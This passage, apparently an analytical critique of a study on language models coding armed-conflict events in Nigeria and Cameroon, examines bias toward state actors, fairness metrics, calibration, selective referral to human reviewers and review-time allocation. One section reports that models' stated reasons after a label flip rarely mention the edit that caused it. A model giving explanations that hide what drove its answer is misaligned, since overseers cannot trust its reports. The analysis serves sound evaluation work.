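With five examples, Llama's difference fell from 10.3 points to almost zero. But Llama still made 25 of these errors, compared with 35 before, and in 13 of them it recorded attacks as battles, which it had never done without examples. Its errors became balanced partly because of these new mistakes. Gemma's difference fell to 4 points with three examples and rose again to 8.1 with five. Mistral and OLMo 2 started at about 3 and 2.5 points, and both ended above 10.

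The choice of examples may matter as much as their number. In Muki and Owolabi's published pool, soldiers or police were the attackers in all five examples of violence against civilians, and state forces took part in all five battles. Such a prompt could lead a model to associate attacks on civilians with soldiers. The paper doesn't compare state and non-state actors under these prompts, so it is unclear whether that happened.

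### Do the models favour state forces?

According to the abstract, the models legitimised state actors in Nigeria 36.5% more often than non-state actors "in identical tactical contexts". That sentence is about the domain-adapted models, but their gaps in the results are 30.7 points for AfroConfliBERT and 31.7 for AfroConfliLLAMA. The closest figure is 36.4 points, for Llama without further training.

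All these numbers measure statistical parity, also called demographic parity. A program satisfies it if it gives a particular answer equally often for two groups. Here the measure is the share of state actors' events that a model labels as attacks on civilians, minus the same share for non-state actors. (The paper's appendix defines the measure on the label "battle", but the results are for violence against civilians.)

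Statistical parity ignores the true label. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) use bank loans to illustrate the problem. If people in one group default more often, a lender who predicted every default correctly would still violate statistical parity. Likewise, if non-state actors attacked civilians in more of the sampled Nigerian events, a model that made no mistakes would still show a gap.

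AfroConfliBERT makes almost no mistakes, so its results show roughly how large the gap in ACLED's labels must be. This calculation assumes that the accuracy and parity figures come from the same 1,000 Nigerian events, 500 in each group.

1. A gap of 30.7 points between groups of 500 means that the model labelled about 154 more non-state events than state events as attacks (0.307 × 500 = 153.5).
2. An accuracy of 97.2% means 28 mistakes.
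3. Each mistake can change the difference between the two counts by one event at most. In ACLED's labels, the difference must therefore lie between about 126 and 181 events.
4. Dividing by 500 gives a gap of between about 25 and 36 points.

So ACLED's labels account for at least 25 of AfroConfliBERT's 30.7 points and may account for all of them. The same calculation for AfroConfliLLAMA, which made 30 mistakes, gives a range of about 26 to 38 points. (Two groups of exactly 500 can't produce a gap of 30.7, so the groups were probably slightly unequal, which barely affects the result.)

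ACLED labelled 273 of the Nigerian events as attacks on civilians. With a gap of this size, state actors would have committed about 60 of them and non-state actors about 210. Sets of events that differ this much are not "identical tactical contexts".

Statistical parity also makes the least accurate model look the fairest. Gemma's gap in Nigeria was 18.2 points, the smallest of the six and well below the gap in ACLED's labels. Gemma wrongly labelled so many events as attacks that it understated the difference in the data.

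For Cameroon, the models' gaps ranged from 4 to 16.4 points. Results from the two domain-adapted models imply that the gap in ACLED's labels was between 4 and 17 points, a range too wide to show how much the models added to that gap.

### The disparities that remain

Hardt and colleagues proposed a different test, equalised odds, which does use the true label. To pass, a model must find the same share of real attacks on civilians for both groups. The share of other events it wrongly labels as attacks must also be the same for both, so a model that makes no mistakes always passes.

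The table gives the figure for state actors minus the figure for non-state actors, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that Muki and Owolabi found statistically significant.

| Model | Real attacks found, Cameroon | Real attacks found, Nigeria | False alarms, Cameroon | False alarms, Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.7 | −1.2 | +2.9 | +2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −3.3* | 0.0 | −4.8 | −17.7* |
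| Mistral 7B | +2.9 | −22.5* | −14.5* | −5.3* |
| OLMo 2 7B | +8.9* | −12.5* | −8.3* | −7.3* |
| AfroConfliBERT | −1.0 | −4.0 | +8.4* | −0.6 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | −3.8 | −6.6* | +1.3 | −0.8 |

Some of these disparities are serious. In Nigeria, Mistral's recognition rate was 22.5 points lower for attacks by state forces than for attacks by others. If there were about 60 state attacks, that gap amounts to 13 or 14 of them. Llama, Mistral and OLMo 2 raised more false alarms about non-state actors in both countries, although Llama's difference in Cameroon could be due to chance. But OLMo 2 was better at finding state attacks in Cameroon, so a single model's errors don't always lean the same way.

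For the domain-adapted models, two of the eight differences are significant, and they point in opposite directions. AfroConfliLLAMA missed more attacks by state forces in Nigeria, a difference of about four events, while AfroConfliBERT raised more false alarms about state forces in Cameroon. With 24 comparisons in the table, chance alone would be expected to produce about one significant difference. These results are much weaker evidence of favouritism than a 30-point gap suggests.

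Equalised odds doesn't compare identical situations either, because "all other events" covers five event types. If non-state actors do more looting, which models often misclassify as an attack on civilians, their events will produce more false alarms even if the identity of the looter doesn't affect the model's output.

A direct test of whether a model treats rebels differently from soldiers would take one report and replace the soldiers with rebels. The paper's methods section describes a change of this kind, from "police" to "unidentified armed group". But the replacements listed in the results are all names for the state's side, such as "security forces", "government troops" and "authorities", so they don't test this difference.

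### Changing the wording

A model's errors could also lean one way because it reacts to loaded language. To test this, Muki and Owolabi edited the notes of about 20 events in each country. Some edits condemned the actor ("unprovoked"), and some excused it ("in self-defense"). Others attributed the report to state media, changed the verb or added a word such as "brutally". The flip rate is the share of edits after which the model changed its label.

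Models sometimes change their answers after any edit, so Muki and Owolabi measured a baseline using neutral edits that should not affect the event type, such as changing "said" to "stated", Monday to Tuesday, "later" to "afterwards" or "two" to "three". The models changed their labels after 12.2% of these edits for Cameroon (11 of 90) and 4.4% for Nigeria (5 of 114).

The highest flip rate in the paper, 66.7%, is for the phrase "violating human rights" in Cameroon. That is four flips in six tests, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.3% to 95.7%. All the sample sizes for individual phrases are multiples of six, the number of models, so this was probably a single event tested once on each model. The 50% flip rate for the verb "engaged" also comes from six tests, three of which flipped.

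"Unprovoked" and "using excessive force" had 114 tests each in both countries, probably 19 events and six models.

| Edit | Flips in Cameroon | Flips in Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| "unprovoked" | 19 of 114 (16.7%) | 24 of 114 (21.1%) |
| "using excessive force" | 17 of 114 (14.9%) | 22 of 114 (19.3%) |
| Neutral edits | 11 of 90 (12.2%) | 5 of 114 (4.4%) |

The effect is well above the baseline in Nigeria but could be chance in Cameroon. The flip rates for each phrase are close enough in the two countries for chance to explain the difference, although Muki and Owolabi conclude that the models weigh the same words differently in different regions. The flip rates for neutral edits differ most between the countries. Across all six models, excusing phrases produced flips in 5% of tests in Nigeria and 10% in Cameroon, about the same as neutral edits.

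OLMo 2 and Mistral changed their labels most often in Nigeria, in 13 and 10 of 38 tests with condemning phrases. AfroConfliBERT changed 3 and AfroConfliLLAMA 4. But the samples for single models are small. The paper makes 96 comparisons between one model's label changes after one type of edit and its changes after neutral edits. Only these results for OLMo 2 and Mistral are significant, and chance could easily produce two significant results in that many comparisons.

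These tests measure how unstable the labels are more than whether the errors lean one way. The flip rate counts any change of label, including from wrong to right. Muki and Owolabi also appear to have picked events on which the models disagreed, so flips would probably be rarer in ordinary records. And some of the phrases are informative, since a reader told that soldiers shot two men while "violating human rights" could reasonably infer that the men were not fighting.

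### The reasons the models gave

Whenever an edit flipped a label, Muki and Owolabi compared the model's stated reasons before and after. They had prompted the model for three short observations: who acted, what they did and why the category fitted. Llama's reasons changed in 43 of its 44 flips, but they mentioned the edit that caused the flip in only 8 of the 44 (18.2%). The share was 16.7% for Gemma, 10.3% for OLMo 2 and 8.3% for Mistral. AfroConfliLLAMA's reasons did not mention the edit in any of its 11 flips.

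In a typical flip, the model gave a new account of the event that left out the one thing that had changed. The test probably lowered these figures somewhat, because it limited each observation to 20 words and some edits replaced a place name with "Location X", which gives a model little to cite.

Muki and Owolabi go further and argue that the invented reasons hide normative bias. Their results don't establish this, because a model could also invent reasons for an answer that came from sensitivity to phrasing. Either way, a person can't rely on a model's explanation to learn why it chose a label.

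### Single records and totals

Most of the errors described here look unremarkable on their own. Someone who checked Gemma's coding of 20 Cameroonian battles would find three or four labelled as attacks on civilians. They might correct each one and blame a badly written note. They would see the lean only if they also counted the mistakes in the other direction and found none. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026), a psychology paper, makes the related point that evidence of unfair treatment in a specific case is often ambiguous.

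Llama with five examples labelled 12 battles as attacks and 13 attacks as battles, so this confusion changed its total for each type by just one. Gemma without examples labelled 62 battles as attacks and no attacks as battles. Those errors alone raise the number of attacks 17% above the true total of 362. To notice the excess, an organisation needs a trusted count for comparison, which an audit of randomly chosen records can provide.

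A model's total for each event type can be correct even when its errors favor one actor. Suppose a model records ten of the army's attacks on civilians as battles, and ten battles started by rebels as attacks on civilians. The total for each event type would be correct, and Muki and Owolabi's measure of directional bias would be close to zero. But the data would show ten too few attacks on civilians by the army and ten too many by the rebels. Finding this bias would require counting each kind of error separately for each actor.

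### Bias in the reference labels

All these measurements assume ACLED's labels are correct. ACLED's codebook describes its data as "reported information", and reports can be biased. Demarest and Langer describe a comparison of US military records from Afghanistan with UCDP's data, which for that conflict came from the media. The comparison showed that the media were more likely to report events in places with mobile phone coverage. In earlier work on Nigeria, the two researchers found that international news sources underrepresented conflict events, especially protests. Local newspapers can fill some of the gaps, but their owners or the state may control what they print. Demarest and Langer found little systematic research on how much this affects the data.

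Coding rules can also treat similar acts differently depending on who commits them. In Muki and Owolabi's material, soldiers' arrest of civilians suspected of links to militants in Djakana counts as a strategic development, while separatists' kidnapping of a truck driver and his assistant in Bukow counts as violence against civilians. The distinction is reasonable because a state has powers of arrest that a rebel group lacks, but not every detention by soldiers is lawful.

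The gap of 25 to 36 points in the Nigerian labels could have several causes. Non-state actors may really have attacked civilians in more of the sampled events, the coding rules may widen the difference, or the available reports may be biased towards the army's version. The study can't separate these explanations. Statistical parity is a poor test of a model, but the gap it measures is still worth investigating.

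A test for equalised odds would not detect bias in the labels. In a hypothetical case, soldiers and rebels each commit 100 attacks on civilians. ACLED's sources repeat the army's claim that 40 of the soldiers' attacks were battles, so researchers record them that way. A model that reproduces every label will find all 60 recorded attacks by soldiers and all 100 by rebels. It will pass the test but miss 40% of the soldiers' actual attacks.

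*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves a general version of this result. If labels are wrong more often for one group than for the other, a model can satisfy equalised odds on those labels and violate it on the true ones. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) reanalysed data on COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending. Some people reoffend without being caught, so the recorded outcomes are incomplete. For most assumed levels of hidden reoffending, the racial disparities were larger than in the recorded data.

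Human labels can also be doubtful without being biased. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), doctoral students Nakamura, Tan and Yean labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and gave 13 language models the same texts and instructions. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The models also tended to disagree about the texts that divided the students. When a model's label differs from a human's, the model is therefore not necessarily wrong, which matters in borderline cases such as the killings in Kumbo.

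Gemma made 62 errors in one direction and none in the other. Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for this pattern, because unclear texts alone should produce some errors in both directions. Gemma also labelled an event in Bai Panya as an attack on civilians, although the published description is of a clash between the military and separatists. Agreement between people and models doesn't rule out a shared bias, because both may have read a note that repeats the army's account.

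Detecting that kind of bias requires evidence from outside the news. Demarest and Langer mention police and NGO records as possible checks, but researchers often lack them, and police records are a poor check when the police committed the violence.

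## Sending uncertain cases to people

An organisation that can't check every record can let the model decide the cases it will probably get right and send the others to a person. This approach, called selective prediction, is a form of flagged review in which the flag is a low confidence score. Muki and Owolabi tested it on events from Nigeria and Cameroon. They concluded that "even the strongest models" need human review for about 47% of cases in Cameroon, but that figure comes from one small model at one threshold. The strongest models in the study reach the same accuracy target without review.

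### From score to referral

Selective prediction is much older than language models. Researchers had worked on it for about 60 years when Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied it to modern neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. It has four steps:

1. Score. The model labels an event and attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1.
2. Calibrate. Analysts compare the scores with how often the model was right on events that already have trusted labels, and adjust the scores to match.
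3. Set a threshold. The organisation decides how low a score it will accept.
4. Accept or refer. Labels that score at or above the threshold go into the dataset, and the other events go to a person.

Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides, and accuracy on accepted cases is the share of those decisions that are right. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should raise accuracy, because the cases with the lowest confidence scores go to people instead. If the scores carried no information about errors, accuracy would stay the same at every threshold, and choosing referrals by score would be no better than choosing them at random.

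For this purpose, the order of the scores matters more than their size. A model that gave 0.6 to all its right answers and 0.5 to all its wrong ones would be badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.55 would separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly.

### Where the scores come from

A classifier normally produces a raw number, or logit, for each possible label. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the highest probability serves as the confidence score. Muki and Owolabi describe their raw scores as softmax probabilities, but they prompt the model to write its own probabilities in its answer, including six decimals under the heading "logits" that must add up to 1. If the analysis used those numbers, the scores are text the model generated and may not match the network's internal probabilities.

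In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) compared written confidence with internal probabilities on another task, in which models judged which of two texts people would prefer. They measured how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. For a version of Mistral 7B, the figure for written confidence was 49% on one dataset and 58% on the other, and internal probabilities were about as poor, at 46% and 61%. For GPT-4-turbo, internal probabilities were clearly better than written confidence (64% against 55%, and 73% against 55%). Judging preferences is more subjective than coding events, so the same model's scores may separate right answers from wrong ones better when it codes events. But an organisation should test the scores it plans to use before relying on them.

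Examples in the prompt can also shape the model's confidence scores. In Muki and Owolabi's pool of solved examples, every riot and strategic development has a confidence between 0.77 and 0.85, and every explosion has at least 0.92. If cases below 0.9 went to a person, a model that copied this pattern would refer every riot and strategic development, however clear the report was.

### Calibration in the two countries

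Muki and Owolabi measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. When the measure is applied to a model's confidence in its own answers, a confidence of 0.9 counts as 0.01 in the average if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower averages are better, and a program that always gave a probability of 0.5 would get 0.25. The open-weight models' raw scores ranged from 0.128 to 0.374 across the two countries, so the worst model did worse than that program.

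They tried two corrections. The first, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number, chosen to fit the labelled data. If there are two possible labels and their logits are 3 apart, the more likely label has a probability of 95%. Dividing by 2 puts the logits 1.5 apart and lowers that probability to 82%. This works when a model is overconfident to a similar degree everywhere. Here it improved the Brier score by less than 0.001 on average.

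Isotonic regression is more flexible. It sorts the labelled cases by score and fits a step function to the share of right answers, requiring only that the steps never go down. This lowered the Brier score by an average of 27.7% in Cameroon and 17.2% in Nigeria. The best scores after calibration were 0.182 for OLMo 2 in Cameroon and 0.116 for Llama in Nigeria.

The staircases show how misleading the raw scores were. In Cameroon, all of Llama's scores below 0.8 mapped to a probability of 0.15. In Nigeria, Mistral's scores up to 0.75 mapped to zero, although that zero may be based on only a few events.

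Muki and Owolabi call calibration mandatory for these models, and it is if people will read the scores as probabilities. But a better Brier score doesn't mean better referrals. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.9. Its Brier score is 0.25. Changing every score to 0.7 improves this to 0.21, but every case still has the same score, so reviewers can't use the scores to choose which cases to check.

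*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) proves that no correction can bring a model closer to perfect referral if it preserves the order of the scores. The order improves only if a correction can move some high scores below lower ones or draws on other information about the case, according to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis that covers the same work. A correction could use the country, for example. With a separate staircase for each country, a raw score of 0.9 from Cameroon can end up below a raw score of 0.85 from Nigeria.

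### A threshold of 0.9

Muki and Owolabi report coverage and accuracy for the four open-weight models at a threshold of 0.9. The table shows their figures converted to cases per 1,000 events.

| Country and model | Model decides | Wrong among these | Accuracy on accepted cases | Referred to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon, Gemma | 280 | 55 | 80.3% | 720 |
| Cameroon, Llama | 640 | 198 | 69.0% | 360 |
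| Cameroon, Mistral | 530 | 100 | 81.1% | 470 |
| Cameroon, OLMo 2 | 450 | 100 | 77.7% | 550 |
| Nigeria, Gemma | 390 | 25 | 93.5% | 610 |
| Nigeria, Llama | 840 | 94 | 88.8% | 160 |
| Nigeria, Mistral | 560 | 30 | 94.6% | 440 |
| Nigeria, OLMo 2 | 510 | 55 | 89.2% | 490 |

Muki and Owolabi recommend Llama for Nigeria because it can decide 84% of cases with nearly 90% accuracy. But Llama was already 86.5% accurate in this test with no referrals, which means 135 errors per 1,000 cases. Reviewers would see only about 41 of those errors, and the other 94 would go straight into the dataset. Mistral would decide far fewer cases but leave only 30 errors among them.

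In Cameroon, Llama's scores were nearly useless for choosing which cases to send to people. Sending 360 cases raised its accuracy on the rest from 66.5% to 69.0%, while choosing 360 at random would have left it unchanged. Mistral's scores were much more informative. Mistral made about 305 errors per 1,000 cases, and 205 of them were among the 470 cases sent to people.

The threshold also means different things for different models, because the published figures use isotonic regression for Gemma and Mistral, temperature scaling for Llama and raw scores for OLMo 2. If isotonic regression had worked fully, Gemma and Mistral would be right on at least 90% of cases with a calibrated score of at least 0.9. They were in Nigeria, but in Cameroon Mistral was right on 81.1% of these cases and Gemma on 80.3%, so both were still overconfident after calibration. This may be because the isotonic regression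 was fitted to too few Cameroonian events. Anyone who relied on the threshold for 90% accuracy there would have got almost twice as many errors as expected.

### Accuracy after review

The accuracy of the finished dataset depends on the reviewers too:

Final accuracy = coverage × model accuracy on accepted cases + (1 − coverage) × reviewer accuracy

For Mistral in Cameroon, with reviewers who are right 95% of the time, this gives 0.53 × 0.811 + 0.47 × 0.95 = 87.6%.

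| | No review | Reviewers 80% accurate | Reviewers 95% accurate | Reviewers never wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon, Mistral | 69.5% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.0% |
| Nigeria, Llama | 86.5% | 87.4% | 89.8% | 90.6% |

In Nigeria, reviewers who are 80% accurate improve the result by less than one point, because Llama was already right on about 74% of the cases it would refer. Reviewers less accurate than that would make the result worse. For Mistral in Cameroon, this break-even point is about 56%.

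As the last column shows, even perfect reviewers can't get the dataset much above 90% in either country, because they never see the mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

The formula has to use reviewers' accuracy on referred cases, which are often harder than average for people too. Jung and colleagues found that human annotators agreed with the majority view 81.5% of the time on cases where the study's models abstained, compared with 90.2% on cases where the models gave a judgment. Reviewers' scores on an ordinary sample of events will therefore probably overstate their accuracy on referred cases, which has to be measured as they do the work.

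### How far the 47% figure goes

The 47% is the share of Cameroonian cases that Mistral referred at a threshold of 0.9. In the appendix, Muki and Owolabi correctly attribute it to open-weight models used without further training, but in the conclusion they attribute it to "even the strongest models". The strongest models in the study are the two domain-adapted ones, which the selective prediction results don't include. Both were more than 94% accurate on the main Cameroonian sample, so they passed the 80% target with no referrals.

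AfroConfliBERT, the less accurate of the two, made 57 errors in 1,000 events. Mistral would leave about 100 errors even if perfect reviewers checked 470 cases. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different samples and the adapted models had trained on notes in ACLED's style. Still, replacing the model appears to improve accuracy more than reviewing nearly half its output. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained to decline uncertain questions. Their apparent advantage came largely from better answers, and much less from better choices about when to decline.

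The figure also doesn't hold for open-weight models in general. At the same threshold, Gemma referred 72% of Cameroonian cases. Llama and OLMo 2 didn't reach 80% accuracy at all.

The evidence is weak even for Mistral, because the analysis of confidence scores probably used only about 200 events per country. Two more details support that number. Llama's reported coverage in Nigeria is 84.5%, which is 169 out of 200. The paper's discussion of results by event type also mentions 56 Nigerian attacks on civilians, close to what a 200-event sample would contain if the full 1,000 had 273. With a sample of that size, Mistral would have been right on 86 of 106 accepted cases in Cameroon. The 95% confidence interval is about 73% to 87%, so Mistral's true accuracy on accepted cases could easily be below the 80% target.

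The share of cases that Mistral needs to refer could also be smaller than 47%. Muki and Owolabi tabulate only two thresholds, 0 and 0.9, and a threshold between them might reach 80% with fewer referrals. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a formula for the smallest share that any method could refer:

Minimum referral = (error rate − target error rate) ÷ (1 − target error rate)

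For Mistral in Cameroon, this is (0.305 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20), or about 13%. Out of 1,000 cases with 305 errors, referring 131 cases that were all errors would leave 174 errors among 869 cases, which is 20%. No real score is that good at finding errors, so the true requirement is above 13%. The formula is most useful as a first check. If even the minimum is more than the staff can review, the organisation needs a better model or a less strict target.

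### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that just meets the target on a labelled sample may miss it on new cases, because agreement in the sample may have been high by chance. Jung and colleagues tested this on judgements of summaries. They set a target of 90% agreement with people, used 500 labelled cases to choose the threshold, and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data.

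| Method | Runs that met the target | Cases decided by models |
|---|---|---|
| Trust GPT-4's scores as they are | 42.0% | 89.6% |
| Use the lowest threshold that met the target on the sample (GPT-4) | 47.5% | 57.7% |
| Jung and colleagues' method | 90.8% | 55.7% |

Their method allows for luck. It starts with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and counts the errors among accepted cases. It then calculates an upper limit on the true error rate, using the exact probabilities of getting that few errors by chance. If the limit is below the target, the method tries a slightly lower threshold, and it stops when a threshold fails. The last threshold to pass is the one to use. The user also chooses how often the procedure may fail, here 10% of the time, which is why it succeeded in about 90% of runs. (It also used a better confidence score and tried cheaper models before GPT-4, so the gain in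 the table isn't all due to the guarantee.)

Geifman and El-Yaniv's earlier version works much the same way, but finds the threshold by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. On a standard image-recognition test, they used about 5,000 labelled images and set a target of 1% error, allowing a one-in-1,000 chance of missing it. The network then classified 78.6% of new images and got 0.92% of those it classified wrong.

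Mistral's threshold in Cameroon would not pass such a test. With 20 errors in 106 accepted cases, the upper limit on the error rate is about 25% if the allowed failure rate is 10%. The organisation could therefore claim 75% accuracy but not 80%, which would require no more than 15 errors in those 106 cases. If Mistral's error rate stayed the same, the organisation would need about 4,000 labelled events to show that it had met the 80% target.

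These methods control the error rate among the cases the model accepts. An organisation that publishes a dataset may care more about the error rate of the whole dataset, including the records people completed. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) provides a guarantee for that rate. Experts first label a random sample from the batch. The method uses their labels to calculate, for each possible threshold, an upper limit on the model's errors as a share of all cases. Experts then label every case on the uncertain side of the chosen threshold.

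The workload depends heavily on the accuracy target. For the whole Cameroonian dataset to be 80% accurate, people would have to correct 105 of Mistral's 305 errors per 1,000. If they made no mistakes, they would need to review about 344 randomly chosen cases, or fewer if they had a score that helped identify errors. Reviewing 470 of Mistral's least confident cases would raise the whole dataset's accuracy to about 90%.

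Candès and colleagues treat the experts' labels as correct, so their guarantee is about agreement with the experts and does not cover errors that the experts and the model share. A guarantee on the overall error rate also does not limit errors in one direction. A dataset could meet a 5% target even if every error recorded an attack on civilians as a battle. The methods let users define what counts as an error, so an organisation could set a separate limit for false legitimation. Testing that limit would take a much larger sample of events, because the sample must include enough labelled attacks on civilians.

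### Learning to defer

Unlike a confidence threshold, learning to defer takes account of the person who receives the case. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed a method for tasks with more than two categories. It trains a classifier and a referral rule together to minimise the errors of the model and the expert combined. If there is no penalty for referring a case, the best rule is to refer it whenever the expert is more likely than the model to be right.

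Learning to defer can reverse the decisions of a simple threshold. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about a killing by unidentified gunmen, and a reviewer with the same short note has a 55% chance. A threshold of 0.7 would send the case to the reviewer, but learning to defer would keep the model's answer. Now suppose soldiers loot a shop, and the model has an 80% chance of being right, while a reviewer who knows ACLED's rule on looting has a 99% chance. The threshold would keep the model's answer, but learning to defer would send the case to the reviewer.

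Newer versions can choose among several experts. In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), each expert has their own cost, and the referral rule can be added to a model that has already been trained. A monitoring organisation could use this to decide whether to send a case to a French-speaking generalist or a more expensive specialist on the separatist conflict.

This method needs data that is hard to get. To learn where each reviewer makes mistakes, it needs events with a trusted label and the reviewer's own answer, given without seeing the model's. Those events must include cases that are easy for the model, because if reviewers have only worked on referred cases, nobody knows how they would do on the others. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) reduces the number of examples needed to learn an expert's errors by choosing which cases to give them.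 Even so, an organisation would have to repeat some of the work whenever a reviewer left or moved to another region. For a small team, a threshold and a few fixed rules, such as sending all looting events to a person, may be a more practical way to get some of the same benefit.

### When the conflict changes

Accuracy guarantees on accepted cases assume that new cases and labelled ones are drawn at random from the same pool. Armed conflicts often break this assumption, for example when a group splits, a ceasefire ends, an army starts using drones, or a local radio station closes and leaves only official accounts. After such a change, the same threshold may no longer give the accuracy it was chosen to ensure.

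According to *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), the expected share of all cases that the model accepts and gets wrong can rise above its calibrated level by no more than the statistical distance between the old cases and the new ones. For example, if 10% of this month's reports describe a kind of attack that was absent from the labelled sample, and the other reports are unchanged, that share can rise by up to 10 percentage points. An organisation that had set a limit of 5% could end up with nearly 15%. The maximum increase is small when little has changed, but the organisation often won't know how much has changed until people have read the new reports.

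Tests on real data show that the size of the change matters. Jung and colleagues calibrated their method on texts written by some chatbots and applied it to texts by others, and it still met its target in more than 90% of runs. This was a mild change, because the task and the kind of user stayed the same. Kotte moved thresholds between different datasets, using open-weight models whose error rate was already above the target, and the thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. OLMo 2's uncalibrated scores suggest a similar danger for conflict data, since the same threshold gave 89.2% accuracy in Nigeria and 77.7% in Cameroon.

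One response is to adjust the threshold continuously as errors are found. Kotte found that this failed in the same 14 transfers but helped when the change was gradual, reducing the rate of missed targets from 60% to 4% in one test. Both results need checking because Kotte's rule, as printed, lowers the threshold after too many errors, which would make the model accept more cases when it should accept fewer.

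Any such adjustment also depends on finding out when accepted answers are wrong. Ordinary referral doesn't show this, because people see only the cases the model was unsure about. The method of Candès and colleagues is better suited to change, since it takes a new random sample from each batch and doesn't assume that this week resembles last week. ACLED publishes about 7,200 events a week, so a weekly sample of 500 would be about 7% of them.

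An organisation that can't afford this can at least recalibrate after any known change and watch for a sudden rise in the share of cases referred. But that share may not rise. If a new militia attacks villages and the model labels the attacks as battles with high confidence, none of the cases reach a reviewer.

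## Dividing limited review time between regions

A confidence threshold may send reviewers more cases than they have time to check, so the organisation must decide which regions' cases come first. Muki and Owolabi recommend human oversight "calibrated to regional difficulty", which suggests more review where the model errs more. That is a reasonable starting point, but error rates alone don't justify it, because a region that is hard for the model may also be slow and hard for reviewers. An hour spent there may correct fewer mistakes than an hour spent elsewhere.

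### Four rules

| Rule | What the organisation needs to know | Which regions tend to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Review the same share of cases everywhere | The number of cases in each region | Regions with many records, whether or not the model errs there |
| Use one confidence threshold everywhere | The model's score for each case | Regions where low scores match actual mistakes |
| Set a threshold for each region so that all reach the same accuracy | Error rates at each score in every region, and the reviewers' accuracy there | Regions that are hard for the model |
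| Review where an hour prevents the most harm | Error rates, minutes per case, the share of errors reviewers fix, and the harm each error does | Regions where errors are quick to fix or very harmful |

The first rule uses nothing the organisation has learned about its model, but it can be applied from the first day. The last two need labelled events from every region, and the last one also requires someone to decide how much worse one error is than another.

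### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Regions A and B each produce 300 flagged cases a week, and the team has 40 hours to check them.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases that are wrong | 40% | 20% |
| Minutes per case | 12 | 4 |
| Errors that reviewers fix | 80% | 90% |
| Errors fixed per hour | 5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 15 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 2.7 |

Checking everything would take 60 hours in A and 20 in B, twice the time available. The next table shows what the team achieves under three of the rules. "Accuracy" is the share of flagged cases with the right label after review.

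| Rule | Hours in A / B | Errors fixed in A / B | Total fixed | Accuracy in A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 60% / 80% |
| Same share (half the cases in each) | 30 / 10 | 48 / 27 | 75 | 76% / 89% |
| Equal accuracy | 39 / 1 | 62 / 3 | 65 | 81% / 81% |
| Most errors fixed per hour | 20 / 20 | 32 / 54 | 86 | 71% / 98% |

The single threshold isn't in the table because its effect depends on the scores. The organisation would lower the threshold until the queue fit into 40 hours. If the model is overconfident in A, few of A's cases would stay in the queue and most of the hours would go to B.

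Under the last rule, reviewers clear B's whole queue before opening any case from A. This fixes the most errors but leaves the widest gap between the regions. If the team had only 20 hours, A would get none of them.

Region A takes priority instead if an error there counts more than about 1.7 times (2.7 ÷ 1.6) as much as an error in B. If it counts double, an hour in A fixes the equivalent of 3.2 errors in B, while an hour in B fixes 2.7. All 40 hours then go to A, where they fix 64 errors.

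A minimum standard also moves hours to A. Suppose the organisation promises every region at least 75% accuracy on flagged cases. It can leave no more than 75 errors in A, so it has to fix 45, which takes about 28 hours. The other 12 hours go to B, and the team fixes 77 errors in all, nine fewer than under the most efficient division. The organisation could not promise A more than 92%, because reviewers would still miss 24 of its 120 errors even if they checked every flagged case.

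An organisation might give errors in A more weight because their consequences are worse. Attacks there may kill more people, or aid agencies may have no other source on which roads are safe. The organisation can check these factual claims. It might also think it unfair for people in A to have a worse record of the violence against them just because a model performs poorly in their language. Measuring regional difficulty can't settle that judgement. Extra review for harder regions usually rests on both kinds of reason, and an organisation should state the weights or minimums it has chosen so that users of the data can object.

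In this example, pursuing fairness through equal accuracy fixes 21 fewer errors than the most efficient division and leaves B at 81% accuracy when B could have reached 98%. Setting a minimum protects A and leaves fewer errors unfixed than equal accuracy does.

The example ignores mistakes that reviewers introduce. If they wrongly change 5% of the correct labels they see, they add 0.15 errors an hour in A and 0.6 in B, where they see far more correct labels. The net reduction in errors falls to 1.45 an hour in A and 2.1 in B. Errors in A then need to count only about 1.45 times as much as errors in B for an hour of review to be worth the same in both regions.

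The example also assumes that errors are spread evenly through each queue. With informative scores, reviewers could start with the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose 60% of the labels are wrong in A's less confident half and 20% in the other half, while the figures for B are 30% and 10%. An hour of review then fixes about 4.1 errors in B's less confident half, 2.4 in A's, 1.4 in the rest of B and 0.8 in the rest of A. The best use of 40 hours is to check the less confident half in both regions, which takes 10 hours in B and 30 in A and fixes about 112 errors. The most efficient split now gives three-quarters of the time to A, the harder region. Better scores also help more here than any change of rule in the table above.

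### How one threshold can widen a gap

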